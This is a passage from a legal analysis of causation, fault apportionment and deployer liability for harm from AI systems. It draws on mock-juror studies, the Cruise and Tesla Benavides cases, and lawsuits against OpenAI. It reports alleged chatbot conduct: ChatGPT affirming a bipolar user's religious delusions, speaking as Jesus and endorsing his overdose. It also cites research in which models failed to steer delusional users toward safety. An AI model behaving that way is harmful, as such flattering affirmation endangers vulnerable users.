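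*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. A court should therefore treat the doctor as an independent check only if she had a practical way to check the output. The developer should also have to give her a usable warning, such as one stating how often the program misses tumours on scans like this one. A notice that "results may be inaccurate" would not help her decide when to doubt the output.

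Even where the doctrine applies, it covers only warnings, so a patient can still allege that the developer trained the program badly. That may be difficult to prove because, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, opaque output makes it harder to tell whether the doctor relied on the program carelessly or the developer tested it inadequately.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

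Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Brown researchers on how AI affects jurors' views of a radiologist's mistake. NEJM AI published the study in June 2025. More than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

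In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, only about a third sided with the patient. A doctor's lawyer therefore has good reason to demand the developer's error rates.

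How a hospital organises the work also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. According to AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had looked both before and after it.

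*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied treatment advice instead, in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

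When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German doctors gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings in either group. Even the lowest of these averages is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not generally think the doctors were unreasonable.

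These experiments concern the doctor's fault more than causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute, and in the radiology cases the radiologist was the defendant. The results cannot show whether jurors would treat a doctor's lapse as relieving a developer of liability. They do suggest that disagreeing with AI is legally risky for doctors, which gives them a reason to defer to the system they are supposed to check.

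### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

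Vasquez fits the description, since she was the only defendant in a criminal case about a system that many people had designed. But companies pay supervisors to exercise judgment, and watching the road was her job. Uber prohibited phone use, the street lighting was adequate, and she had time to act. If supervisors could always blame the system, they would have less reason to check it.

That reply justifies holding Vasquez responsible, but not her alone. A civil court can hold both the supervisor and the company liable, and an employer usually has to pay for its staff's negligence anyway. Elish's argument is stronger in criminal law and in civil cases where the supervisor is a customer, such as *Benavides*, where the jury assigned the driver the other 67% of the fault.

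### Was the oversight real?

Whether a supervisor was negligent depends partly on the working conditions, so a court should consider those conditions before also holding the supervisor liable.

| Question | Vasquez | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Was there time to react? | Yes, if she was watching the road, but not if she waited for the alert | Only if he could reach the customer before she took the tablet |
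| What information did the system show? | Nothing about Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact | Did he see the whole exchange and her warfarin prescription, or only "possible interaction"? |
| How many alerts were there? | Very few, so she had long periods with little to do | How many did he receive per shift, and how many were false? |
| Was there authority to stop the system? | Yes, she could brake or steer at any time | Could he correct the answer and contact her, or only close the alert? |

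Suppose the pharmacist receives 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and only 12 concern a real danger. He has at most two minutes per alert. False alarms may also make him trust the system less. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists checked prescriptions with an AI that intervened when it disagreed with them. When it wrongly challenged a correct decision, their trust fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when the same kind of wrong advice had been on the screen from the start. The study did not measure whether they ignored later alerts.

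If the alert was one of 240 and did not mention warfarin, a jury could find that the pharmacist was not negligent and that the chain had designed a poor check. If it was one of five and showed the whole exchange, he was probably negligent. Even then, his mistake would be unlikely to relieve the model company of liability, because a missed alert is a foreseeable part of the danger of wrong drug advice.

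The pharmacist's dismissal of the alert must also pass the but-for test to count as a factual cause of the bleed. Suppose he had an 80% chance of reaching the customer in time. On the figures for people with ulcers, the right answer from the assistant had a 52.5% chance of preventing her bleed. If she was no more likely to listen to him than to the assistant, his call had a 0.8 × 52.5%, or 42%, chance of preventing it. The wrong answer would then be a factual cause, but his dismissal of the alert would not. If 90% of customers heed a pharmacist's call, compared with 70% who heed the assistant, the chance that his call would have prevented the bleed rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 75%, or 54%, and both would be factual causes.

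## Step six: when the victim was unusually vulnerable

The pharmacy customer's old ulcer made her bleed far worse than most people would have, and the chain may not have known about it. Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, which judges often express by saying that defendants take their victims as they find them, the chain must still pay for the whole injury.

### The rule and its sources

American lawyers usually trace the rule to *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891). *Eggshell Economics* (Calandrillo and Buehler, 2013) recounts how a 12-year-old Wisconsin boy kicked a 14-year-old classmate on the shin, unaware that the classmate had hurt the leg in a sledding accident. The kick would have bruised most boys, but it permanently disabled this one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the kicker liable for the whole injury, whether or not he could have foreseen it.

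That kick was deliberate, but the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962) concerned carelessness. Molten metal burned a factory worker's lip, and the burn set off a cancer to which his tissue was already predisposed. He died three years later. Nobody could have expected cancer from a splash of metal, but the court held that a foreseeable burn was enough for liability, even after *The Wagon Mound*.

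Section 31 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts covers existing mental conditions as well as physical ones. Its drafters searched for an American decision that rejected the rule and found none. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) requires jurors to award full compensation even if "a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury".

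### What the victim must still prove

The eggshell rule increases what a liable defendant pays, but the plaintiff must still prove duty, breach and factual cause. The casebook chapter *Proximate Cause* illustrates this with *Benn v. Thomas* (1994), in which a careless driver ran into a van carrying Loras Benn, who had a history of heart disease. Benn bruised his chest, broke his ankle and died of a heart attack six days later. The jury awarded $17,000 for the injuries and nothing for the death. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not explained the rule to the jury. Benn's estate still had to prove that the crash caused the heart attack, and the medical evidence conflicted.

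The customer in step three who was allergic to ibuprofen would have difficulty using the rule, even though section 31 also covers harm of an unexpected type. The court in *Benn* started from an injury for which the driver was already liable, and the customer has no such injury because she never bled.

A defendant is still responsible for the full harm if the victim helped to create the weakness. Calandrillo and Buehler cite a 1911 New York case in which a taxi company had to pay for the death of a man whose alcoholism had turned broken bones into a fatal illness. Courts have so far refused to treat religious belief the same way. If the customer refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, the pharmacy chain would probably not have to pay for the harm a transfusion would have prevented.

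### Mental illness

At first, courts applied the rule only to physical weaknesses. They distrusted claims for mental injury, especially from people with no physical injury, because they feared invented symptoms and unlimited liability.

In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl came out of a minor car crash with no bodily injury but began to behave strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The Second Circuit held that she could recover for the illness if the crash had triggered it, though the defendants could try to show that she would have developed it anyway. In *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984), a carpenter who spent four hours a day on bodybuilding suffered whiplash and then an irreversible psychosis. The trial judge cut his award from $500,000 to $30,000, but a New York appeals court restored the full $500,000.

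Most states now apply the eggshell rule to existing mental illness, according to Calandrillo and Buehler. But many American courts still restrict claims for purely mental harm when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and the rule cannot help a claimant who loses at that stage. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports that Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man with no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, claims ChatGPT's constant affirmation put him in hospital for more than 60 days. OpenAI cannot blame his delusions on an earlier diagnosis, but if the court requires a physical injury, he may have more trouble than a user who took an overdose.

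English law is more generous in one respect. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a driver came out of a collision unhurt, but his long-standing chronic fatigue syndrome returned. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the careless driver could be liable because he should have foreseen some personal injury, whether physical or psychiatric. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought it "of no significance" that the victim had "an eggshell personality". Australian courts have rejected the decision. It also suits road collisions, which can easily cause physical injury, better than conversations. An English chatbot user would probably have to show that the company had exposed him to a risk of physical injury, for example because its chatbot encouraged him to harm himself.

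Mark Levy and Saul Rosenberg, whose objections Calandrillo and Buehler discuss, warn that courts can mistake an illness that merely followed an accident for one the accident caused. They want experts to investigate the claimant's life before and after the event. Such an investigation is easier in a chatbot case than after a car crash, because the logs may contain months of dated messages about the user's state of mind.

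### Fragile or already declining?

A victim who was fragile but stable recovers the whole loss. If the victim's condition was already getting worse, the defendant pays only for the additional harm. Canadian lawyers call the first victim a "thin skull" and the second a "crumbling skull".

In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), an extreme case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a carelessly exposed electric wire and died of the shock. The New Hampshire court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company should pay very little.

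Courts disagree about old conditions that had caused no symptoms. New Jersey Courts' *Aggravation of the Preexisting Disability* (1997) sets different rules for damages depending on whether the condition was causing symptoms at the time of the accident. The Utah Supreme Court (2013) refused to make a defendant pay for everything just because the victim had no symptoms at the time, since a condition without symptoms can still cause part of the later harm. The same court held in 1999 that the defendant pays for the whole injury if jurors cannot separate the two causes. That rule would help many claimants with a mental illness, because experts can seldom say how much of a breakdown came from each cause.

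In the pharmacy example, suppose the bleed would have cost an ordinary customer $200,000. It cost this customer $1,000,000, and if her ulcer was stable, the chain owes her all of it. Now suppose that $400,000 of her loss lies in the future, and that the ulcer had a 30% chance of causing that part anyway. The deduction is:

0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000

She then receives $880,000. English and Canadian courts discount future losses in this way. An American court that asks only what is more likely than not might deduct nothing for a 30% chance.

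The court should not make a further deduction for the chance that the ulcer would have caused *this* bleed without the ibuprofen. She had to overcome that possibility at step one, and once she has proved factual cause, the court treats that cause as certain.

### The man with bipolar disorder

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and managed it with regular treatment. That autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. On 1 March 2025 he wrote that he believed he was "the son of man", and later in the conversation that he worried he was "in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT allegedly described a "powerful spiritual awakening" and possibly a divine calling. Three weeks later it was allegedly answering him as Jesus.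 On 28 March he took an overdose. He could not breathe on his own and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

Lines's diagnosis does not defeat his claim, but he receives full damages only if he was stable. The complaint contains the strongest evidence that he was not. On 10 February, nearly three weeks before the "son of man" conversation, he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago, and the plane diverted to Denver. Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions* summarises his case as a claim that ChatGPT escalated a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion, which is a claim for worsening an existing episode. Lines can reply that he was already using ChatGPT several times a week, and that his questions had turned to religion before the flight. But most of the encouragement he quotes came after the flight.

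What OpenAI would owe depends on the counterfactual.

| What would probably have happened with a safer ChatGPT | What OpenAI would owe |
|---|---|
| No serious manic episode | All his losses |
| A shorter or milder episode and no overdose | The losses from the overdose and from the extra illness |
| The same episode but no overdose | The losses from the overdose |
| The same episode and the same overdose | Nothing |

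The second and third rows fit the allegations best. Lines says he had never had suicidal thoughts before March 2025, and that ChatGPT endorsed his decision in the last hours before the overdose. If he proves this, the flight matters much less, because the overdose is a separate injury and a person can be manic without attempting suicide. He must still overcome the rule on suicide from step four, which the eggshell rule does not change. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions raise the same question about what would have happened anyway.

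### What the clinical evidence can prove

Tech Justice Law cites research from 2019 and earlier that found religious delusions in about 15–33% of manic episodes among people with bipolar disorder. It uses the figure to argue that OpenAI should have recognised the signs, but OpenAI can use it to argue that such delusions were common before ChatGPT existed.

In a newer study of chatbots, psychiatrists led by Søren Østergaard at Aarhus University searched the records of about 54,000 Danish patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Worsening delusions were the most common problem. The true number could be much higher, because staff record chatbot use only if they learn of it. But the records don't show whether these patients would have got worse without a chatbot.

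Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues at King's College London tested eight language models in simulated conversations with users who were developing delusions. In about 40% of the 128 conversations, the model never tried to steer the user towards safety. The experiment involved no real patients, so it is better evidence of a defect than of causation.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's research. A study published a week before the overdose found that people who used ChatGPT for emotional expression tended to be lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot. In a later test, a newer model than the one Lines used met OpenAI's standards in only 27% of challenging conversations about mental health. Tech Justice Law infers that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical conversations. That inference is weak because the test used a different model and deliberately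 difficult conversations.

None of this establishes what happened to Lines. It would help a jury more to see his doctors' notes from before and after the flight, and to know when he slept, took his medication and wrote to ChatGPT.

### Vulnerable users are foreseeable

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users discussed suicide each week (step four) and that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people a week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (The complaint miscalculates the second figure as 800,000.) Tech Justice Law puts weekly users at 900 million by mid-2026. If the percentages stayed the same, the two figures would rise to 1.35 million and 630,000. The estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

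The eggshell rule matters less when a company has that many vulnerable users, because the rule's main effect is to make defendants pay for harm whose extent they could not foresee. The dispute returns to breach, which depends on what a reasonable company would do for users it knows it has. OpenAI can point out that it published the estimates seven months after Lines's overdose. But it did not need them to know that bipolar disorder is common, since about 3% of American adults have it. Lines had also told ChatGPT that he had it.

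Calandrillo and Buehler would abolish the eggshell rule. They want defendants to pay only for the foreseeable extent of an injury, with insurance covering the rest. One of their reasons is unfair surprise, which is a reasonable complaint from a driver who causes one serious crash in a lifetime. It is much weaker from a company that injures people in large numbers. Suppose that one injured pharmacy customer in 100 loses $1,000,000 and the others lose $200,000 each. The average loss is:

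0.99 × $200,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $208,000

The rule raises the chain's average bill by only 4%, an increase the chain can budget for. Without the rule, each fragile customer would have to bear the $800,000 loss herself or insure against a weakness she may not know she has.

### May a company design for ordinary users?

OpenAI's better argument is that a company may design its product for ordinary people. Peanut butter is not defective merely because it can kill someone with an allergy. One of California's tests for a design defect depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect. A chatbot that refused to discuss scripture or play a character would be worse for almost everybody. On 16 February, six days after the flight, Lines asked the chatbot whether Mormon scripture calls Christ the son of man. A theology student might ask the same question, and a reasonable company would let its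 chatbot answer.

American law usually requires a warning about an allergen when a substantial number of people are allergic to it. Half a million people a week is a substantial number, even if it is only 0.07% of users. But a general warning may do little for someone in a manic episode, who may not believe it applies to him.

The comparison with peanut butter also fails because the manufacturer cannot know who is eating from the jar. By 1 March, Lines had allegedly told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and his worry that he was deluded. ChatGPT could refuse to speak as Jesus to a user who has written those things and still do it for the theology student. Lines alleges that when he asked to speak with God in October 2025, after OpenAI had updated its safeguards, ChatGPT replied that it could not impersonate a divine being. If so, a safer response was technically possible by then, though he must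 still prove that OpenAI could have built it by March and that it would have prevented his overdose.

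## Step seven: dividing the loss among those who caused it

The court uses causation to decide who is liable. If several people are liable, it must also decide how much each of them pays, which lawyers call apportionment. It first separates any harm that only some of them caused, then divides the rest according to fault.

### Harm that can be split by cause

A defendant who caused only some of a victim's injuries pays only for those. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from reports that Cruise commissioned.

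| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Who could be liable for the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | The Nissan's driver |
| 0 to 0.2 after | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her | The Nissan's driver, and Cruise if the robotaxi should have braked sooner |
| 1.8 to 8.8 after | The robotaxi, which has just stopped, pulls over and drags her about 20 feet | Cruise, and possibly the Nissan's driver |

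Cruise could not be liable for injuries from the first impact, because its car did nothing to cause it. On the second impact, Koopman notes that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Instead it sped up slightly. The case against Cruise is strongest for the dragging. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of the reports Cruise commissioned accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

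Another of those reports stressed that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. That makes the driver a factual cause of all the injuries, but it does not relieve Cruise of liability for the injuries its car added. Whether the driver must also pay for the injuries from the dragging depends on scope of liability. It is foreseeable that a second car will hit a pedestrian knocked into traffic, but less foreseeable that the car will stop and then drive off with her underneath.

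Cruise later admitted that its crash report to the federal regulator had left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The dragging caused the injuries that Cruise could least easily blame on the other driver. Cruise settled with the woman, so no jury had to divide responsibility for her injuries between Cruise and that driver.

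A jury would have found it difficult to decide which car caused which injury. Doctors can probably trace scraped skin to the dragging, but they may not be able to tell which car broke a bone. Under section 433B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant who wants to pay for only part of the harm must prove which part it caused. If it cannot, the court treats the harm as indivisible.

A death is always an indivisible injury. The pharmacy customer's bleed is also indivisible, because the wrong answer and her disregard of the packet did not cause separate injuries that a doctor could tell apart.

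### Who pays when one defendant cannot

Courts divide the loss from an indivisible harm by comparative fault. On the New Mexico Supreme Court's standard verdict form, *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025), jurors enter the victim's total damages without reduction, then assign each person at fault a percentage, with the percentages totaling 100%.

Suppose the jury in the pharmacy case assigns 45% of the fault to the chain, 35% to the model company and 20% to the customer. The chain's 45% includes the pharmacist's fault, because an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work. The customer cannot recover the $200,000 that corresponds to her own 20%. If both companies can pay, she receives $800,000 under any of the rules below. But suppose the model company is insolvent.

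| Rule | The chain pays | The customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $660,000 | $340,000 |
| Reallocation | $692,308 | $307,692 |
| Joint and several liability | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the customer cannot recover the insolvent model company's $350,000. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the whole $800,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other, which is called contribution, but here the chain would be claiming from an insolvent company. English law and the EU directive (step two) also let the customer claim the whole amount from either company.

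California voters adopted the mixed rule in 1986 as Proposition 51. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as pain. If $600,000 of the customer's loss is economic and $400,000 is not, the chain owes:

0.8 × $600,000 + 0.45 × $400,000 = $480,000 + $180,000 = $660,000

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, reallocates the insolvent company's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The chain and the customer are at fault in the ratio 45 to 20, so the chain pays 45/65 of the loss.

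The usual objection to joint liability is that it makes one company pay for another's fault. That objection is weak when a deployer has to pay for its developer. The pharmacy chain chose the model company and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance, whereas the customer may not have known the company existed. The objection is stronger when the other wrongdoer is a stranger, like the Nissan's driver.

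California also has an exception for companies that supply the same defective product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a bicycle company wanted to shift part of an injured rider's non-economic loss to another company in the bicycle's supply chain. The California Court of Appeal refused, holding that Proposition 51 does not divide strict liability among companies in one product's chain of distribution. If the assistant and the model inside it count as one product, the pharmacy chain would owe 80% of the non-economic loss too, and its bill would rise from $660,000 to $800,000.

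The customer would have to win in strict liability to use this exception. The chain would reply that it was providing a pharmacy service. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb* (1985), holding that a pharmacy is not strictly liable for the prescription drugs it dispenses. A chat assistant that answers thousands of customers without a pharmacist looks much more like a product, but no California appellate court appears to have decided the point.

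### The Benavides award

The jury in *Benavides* valued the losses at $129 million: $59 million for the parents of Naibel Benavides Leon and $70 million for Dillon Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such claims in 2006, so Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

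McGee had already settled with the victims, so he was not a defendant at the trial. The jury could still assign him a percentage of the fault under *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that jurors must compare a defendant's fault with that of everyone else who contributed to the accident. His share came to $86.43 million. The victims can keep whatever he paid in the settlement, but they cannot collect the rest of his share from Tesla.

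The law firm Hanson Bridgett points out that if a self-driving truck had no human driver, there would be nobody to take two-thirds of the fault. Several liability therefore gives a company a financial reason to keep a human supervisor, even one who rarely prevents accidents.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". The cap is $387 million if calculated from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but only $127.71 million if calculated from Tesla's own share, which would put the award over the cap.

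Tesla argued after the trial that the smaller figure is correct, because otherwise a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. It acknowledged that Florida's highest court had not expressly decided the point. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla's appeal, goes further and says that *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023) "effectively forecloses" the victims' reading. In that case the court compared the punitive damages with the compensation left after the reduction for fault.

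Tesla's reading fits the statute's wording better, since the judgment awards the victims $42.57 million, not $129 million. But the 1% example is weaker than it seems, because punitive damages punish a company's behaviour, and a company can behave outrageously and still be a small part of the cause of one accident.

Tesla and the foundation also argue that the US Constitution bars punitive damages here from exceeding compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

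| If the appeals court upholds liability and | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|
| leaves the award alone | $242.57 million |
| bases the cap on Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation | $85.14 million |
| rejects punitive damages | $42.57 million |

### If the driver had been the one to sue

McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla, but the victims could still recover because they had done nothing wrong. States bar or reduce a claim because of the claimant's own fault, while a third person's fault affects only how much of the loss each defendant pays.

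If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, he would have received nothing in most states because of his 67% share of the fault, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Those states reject a claim if the claimant bears more than half of the fault, and some also reject it at exactly half. California and New York have no such cut-off, so he would have received $330,000 there on a $1,000,000 loss. Florida had none either until 2023, when its legislature barred most negligence claimants who are more than 50% at fault.

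The cut-off matters most when the person suing was also supposed to supervise the system. If a jury puts 60% of the blame for a crash on the driver, the carmaker might have to pay 40% of his passenger's loss but none of his own.

### When one of the causes is a crime

A jury that compares a careless company with a murderer will probably assign the murderer most of the fault. Under several liability, the victim's family would then collect very little, since murderers can rarely pay.

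In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman had shot a customer in a shop's car park. The Florida Supreme Court did not let the jury assign the gunman a percentage of the fault, because the shop's fault was failing to protect customers from that kind of attack. California takes the opposite approach. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an appeals court upheld a verdict that assigned 75% of the fault for an assault on a bar's customer to the attacker and 20% to the bar, so the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic loss.

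The difference could affect what the suits against OpenAI are worth. If OpenAI lost the Florida State University case, Vandana Joshi could cite *Merrill* to argue that it must pay the gunman's share too. Florida changed the rule in 2023 for suits against property owners over poor security, but that change does not obviously cover a chatbot company. If a California court applied its own law in the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI could ask jurors to assign most of the fault to the shooter. If they did, OpenAI would owe much less for the families' non-economic losses.

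### Contracts between developer and deployer

The companies can agree in advance who will bear the final cost. Suppose the model company is solvent after all and the pharmacy chain has paid the customer the full $800,000. The chain could normally claim $350,000 in contribution. But if their contract caps the model company's liability at one year's fees, which were $50,000, the chain may recover only that amount.

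The contract may also include an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other. If the chain promised to indemnify the model company against customers' claims, the chain bears the whole $800,000, even in a state with several liability.

The contract does not bind the customer, who did not sign it. She can sue either company, and a court will hold each liable as if the contract did not exist. An indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay, so a deployer that relies on a small developer's promise should ask for proof of insurance.

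### What do the percentages measure?

The percentages do not measure causation. The crash would not have happened if McGee had been watching the road or if the car had braked. Both failures were necessary, so neither caused two-thirds of the crash. Florida's standard instructions used to ask jurors what percentage of the total fault each person had "caused". The Florida Supreme Court's *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* (2020) replaced "caused" with "apportion" in product cases because it is unclear how anyone can cause fault.

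Under section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment, jurors should consider how each person behaved, including what that person knew about the risk, and how strongly the behaviour was connected to the harm. The section does not set a weight for each factor. The comparison is even harder in a product case. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the *Benavides* victims relied only on strict liability at trial, so the jurors had to compare a driver's carelessness with a car's defect.

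Critics say that courts have no method for setting these percentages. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind a school minibus, and a driver who was going too fast hit her. The trial judge assigned the girl 90% of the fault, the appeal court 70% and the UK Supreme Court 50%, by three votes to two. All three courts worked from the same findings about the accident. Lord Reed, writing for the majority, accepted that no apportionment can be shown to be correct.

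The economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez have proposed dividing the loss by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that bases each person's share on how much harm that person adds to what the others would have caused. When every cause is necessary, the shares are equal, so Tesla would have owed half of the $129 million, or $64.5 million. The formula is consistent, but it does not account for blame, so the pharmacy customer who overlooked a warning would bear as much as the company that built the faulty model. The result also depends on how the court counts the causes. If it counts the chain, the model company and the customer, each bears a third. If the pharmacist's lapse was also necessary and the court counts it separately, each share is a quarter, and the chain pays two of them.

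A jury's rough judgment is better than that, and better than the old rule that any carelessness by the victim defeated the claim. But rough figures are a poor basis for a strict cut-off. Under Florida's present rule, the Scottish girl would have received nothing if she was found 90% or 70% at fault, and half her loss if she was found 50% at fault.

Jurors may not know about the cut-off. RumbergerKirk's *Navigating the Shift* describes a Florida case about an older cut-off for intoxicated claimants, in which a lawyer told jurors that a claimant who was 50% or more at fault would recover nothing. The trial judge sustained an objection, and the appeals court agreed that lawyers may not explain the mathematical effect of a percentage. The rule is meant to stop jurors from choosing a figure to reach the result they want. But jurors who see little difference between 55% and 45% may unintentionally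 leave a claimant with nothing.

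## Which standard should govern deployers

The seven steps assume that the victim has already proved a breach or a defect. The standard of liability determines what counts as a breach or defect, and that standard is unsettled for deployers. It also affects causation, because it determines what the court treats as corrected when it asks whether the injury would still have happened.

### Does a deployer sell a product?

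American courts apply strict product liability to companies that sell products, but usually only negligence to those that provide services. Information is hard to classify as either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products. The court compared a chart to a compass, which a pilot uses directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to read charts.

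Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that someone was hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. She doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's output is more like a chart or a book. In her view, courts should instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. ChatGPT would then resemble a product, since every user gets the same underlying code, while a system fine-tuned on one law firm's work would be more like a service.

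Courts in the social media addiction litigation have disagreed about whether product liability applies. The California court that later tried *K.G.M.* rejected product liability because users do not all experience a platform in the same way, so the jury considered only negligence. A federal court hearing similar claims examined the platforms' features one by one and let product liability claims over several features proceed. Judge Conway's approach in *Garcia* (step four) was closer to the federal court's.

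Even if an assistant is a product, a deployer can be strictly liable for it only if the deployer counts as one of its sellers. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery from a third-party seller exploded and burned the buyer. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, although it had never owned the battery, because it had stored and shipped it, taken the payment and controlled the seller's contact with the customer. A year later, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Amazon had never held title to the product.

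A test based on title works poorly for AI, because deployers usually rent access to a model and have no title to transfer. Under *Bolger*, the pharmacy chain would probably be a seller, since customers can reach the assistant only through the chain. The chain's main defence would be the argument from *Murphy* (step seven) that it provides a pharmacy service.

### When a company answers for its chatbot

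A deployer can be liable for its chatbot's statements even if the chatbot is not a product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's "separate legal entity" defence (step three). It held the airline liable under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another.

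Jake Moffatt also had to prove reliance on the answer, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on it. The damages were $650.88 before interest and fees, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. That amount fits the counterfactual, because a customer who got the right answer could have applied for the discount before flying.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as an employee. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence however carefully it supervised them, but that rule does not yet cover software, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law could attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without making the system a legal person.

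### One wrong answer under six standards

Because the pharmacy customer had an ulcer, the right answer would have had a 52.5% chance of preventing her bleed (step one). The standard determines whether a court uses that figure.

In negligence, the chain's wrong is careless testing, not the answer itself. Suppose careful testing had an 80% chance of catching the error. The chance that it would have prevented the bleed is:

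0.8 × 52.5% = 42%

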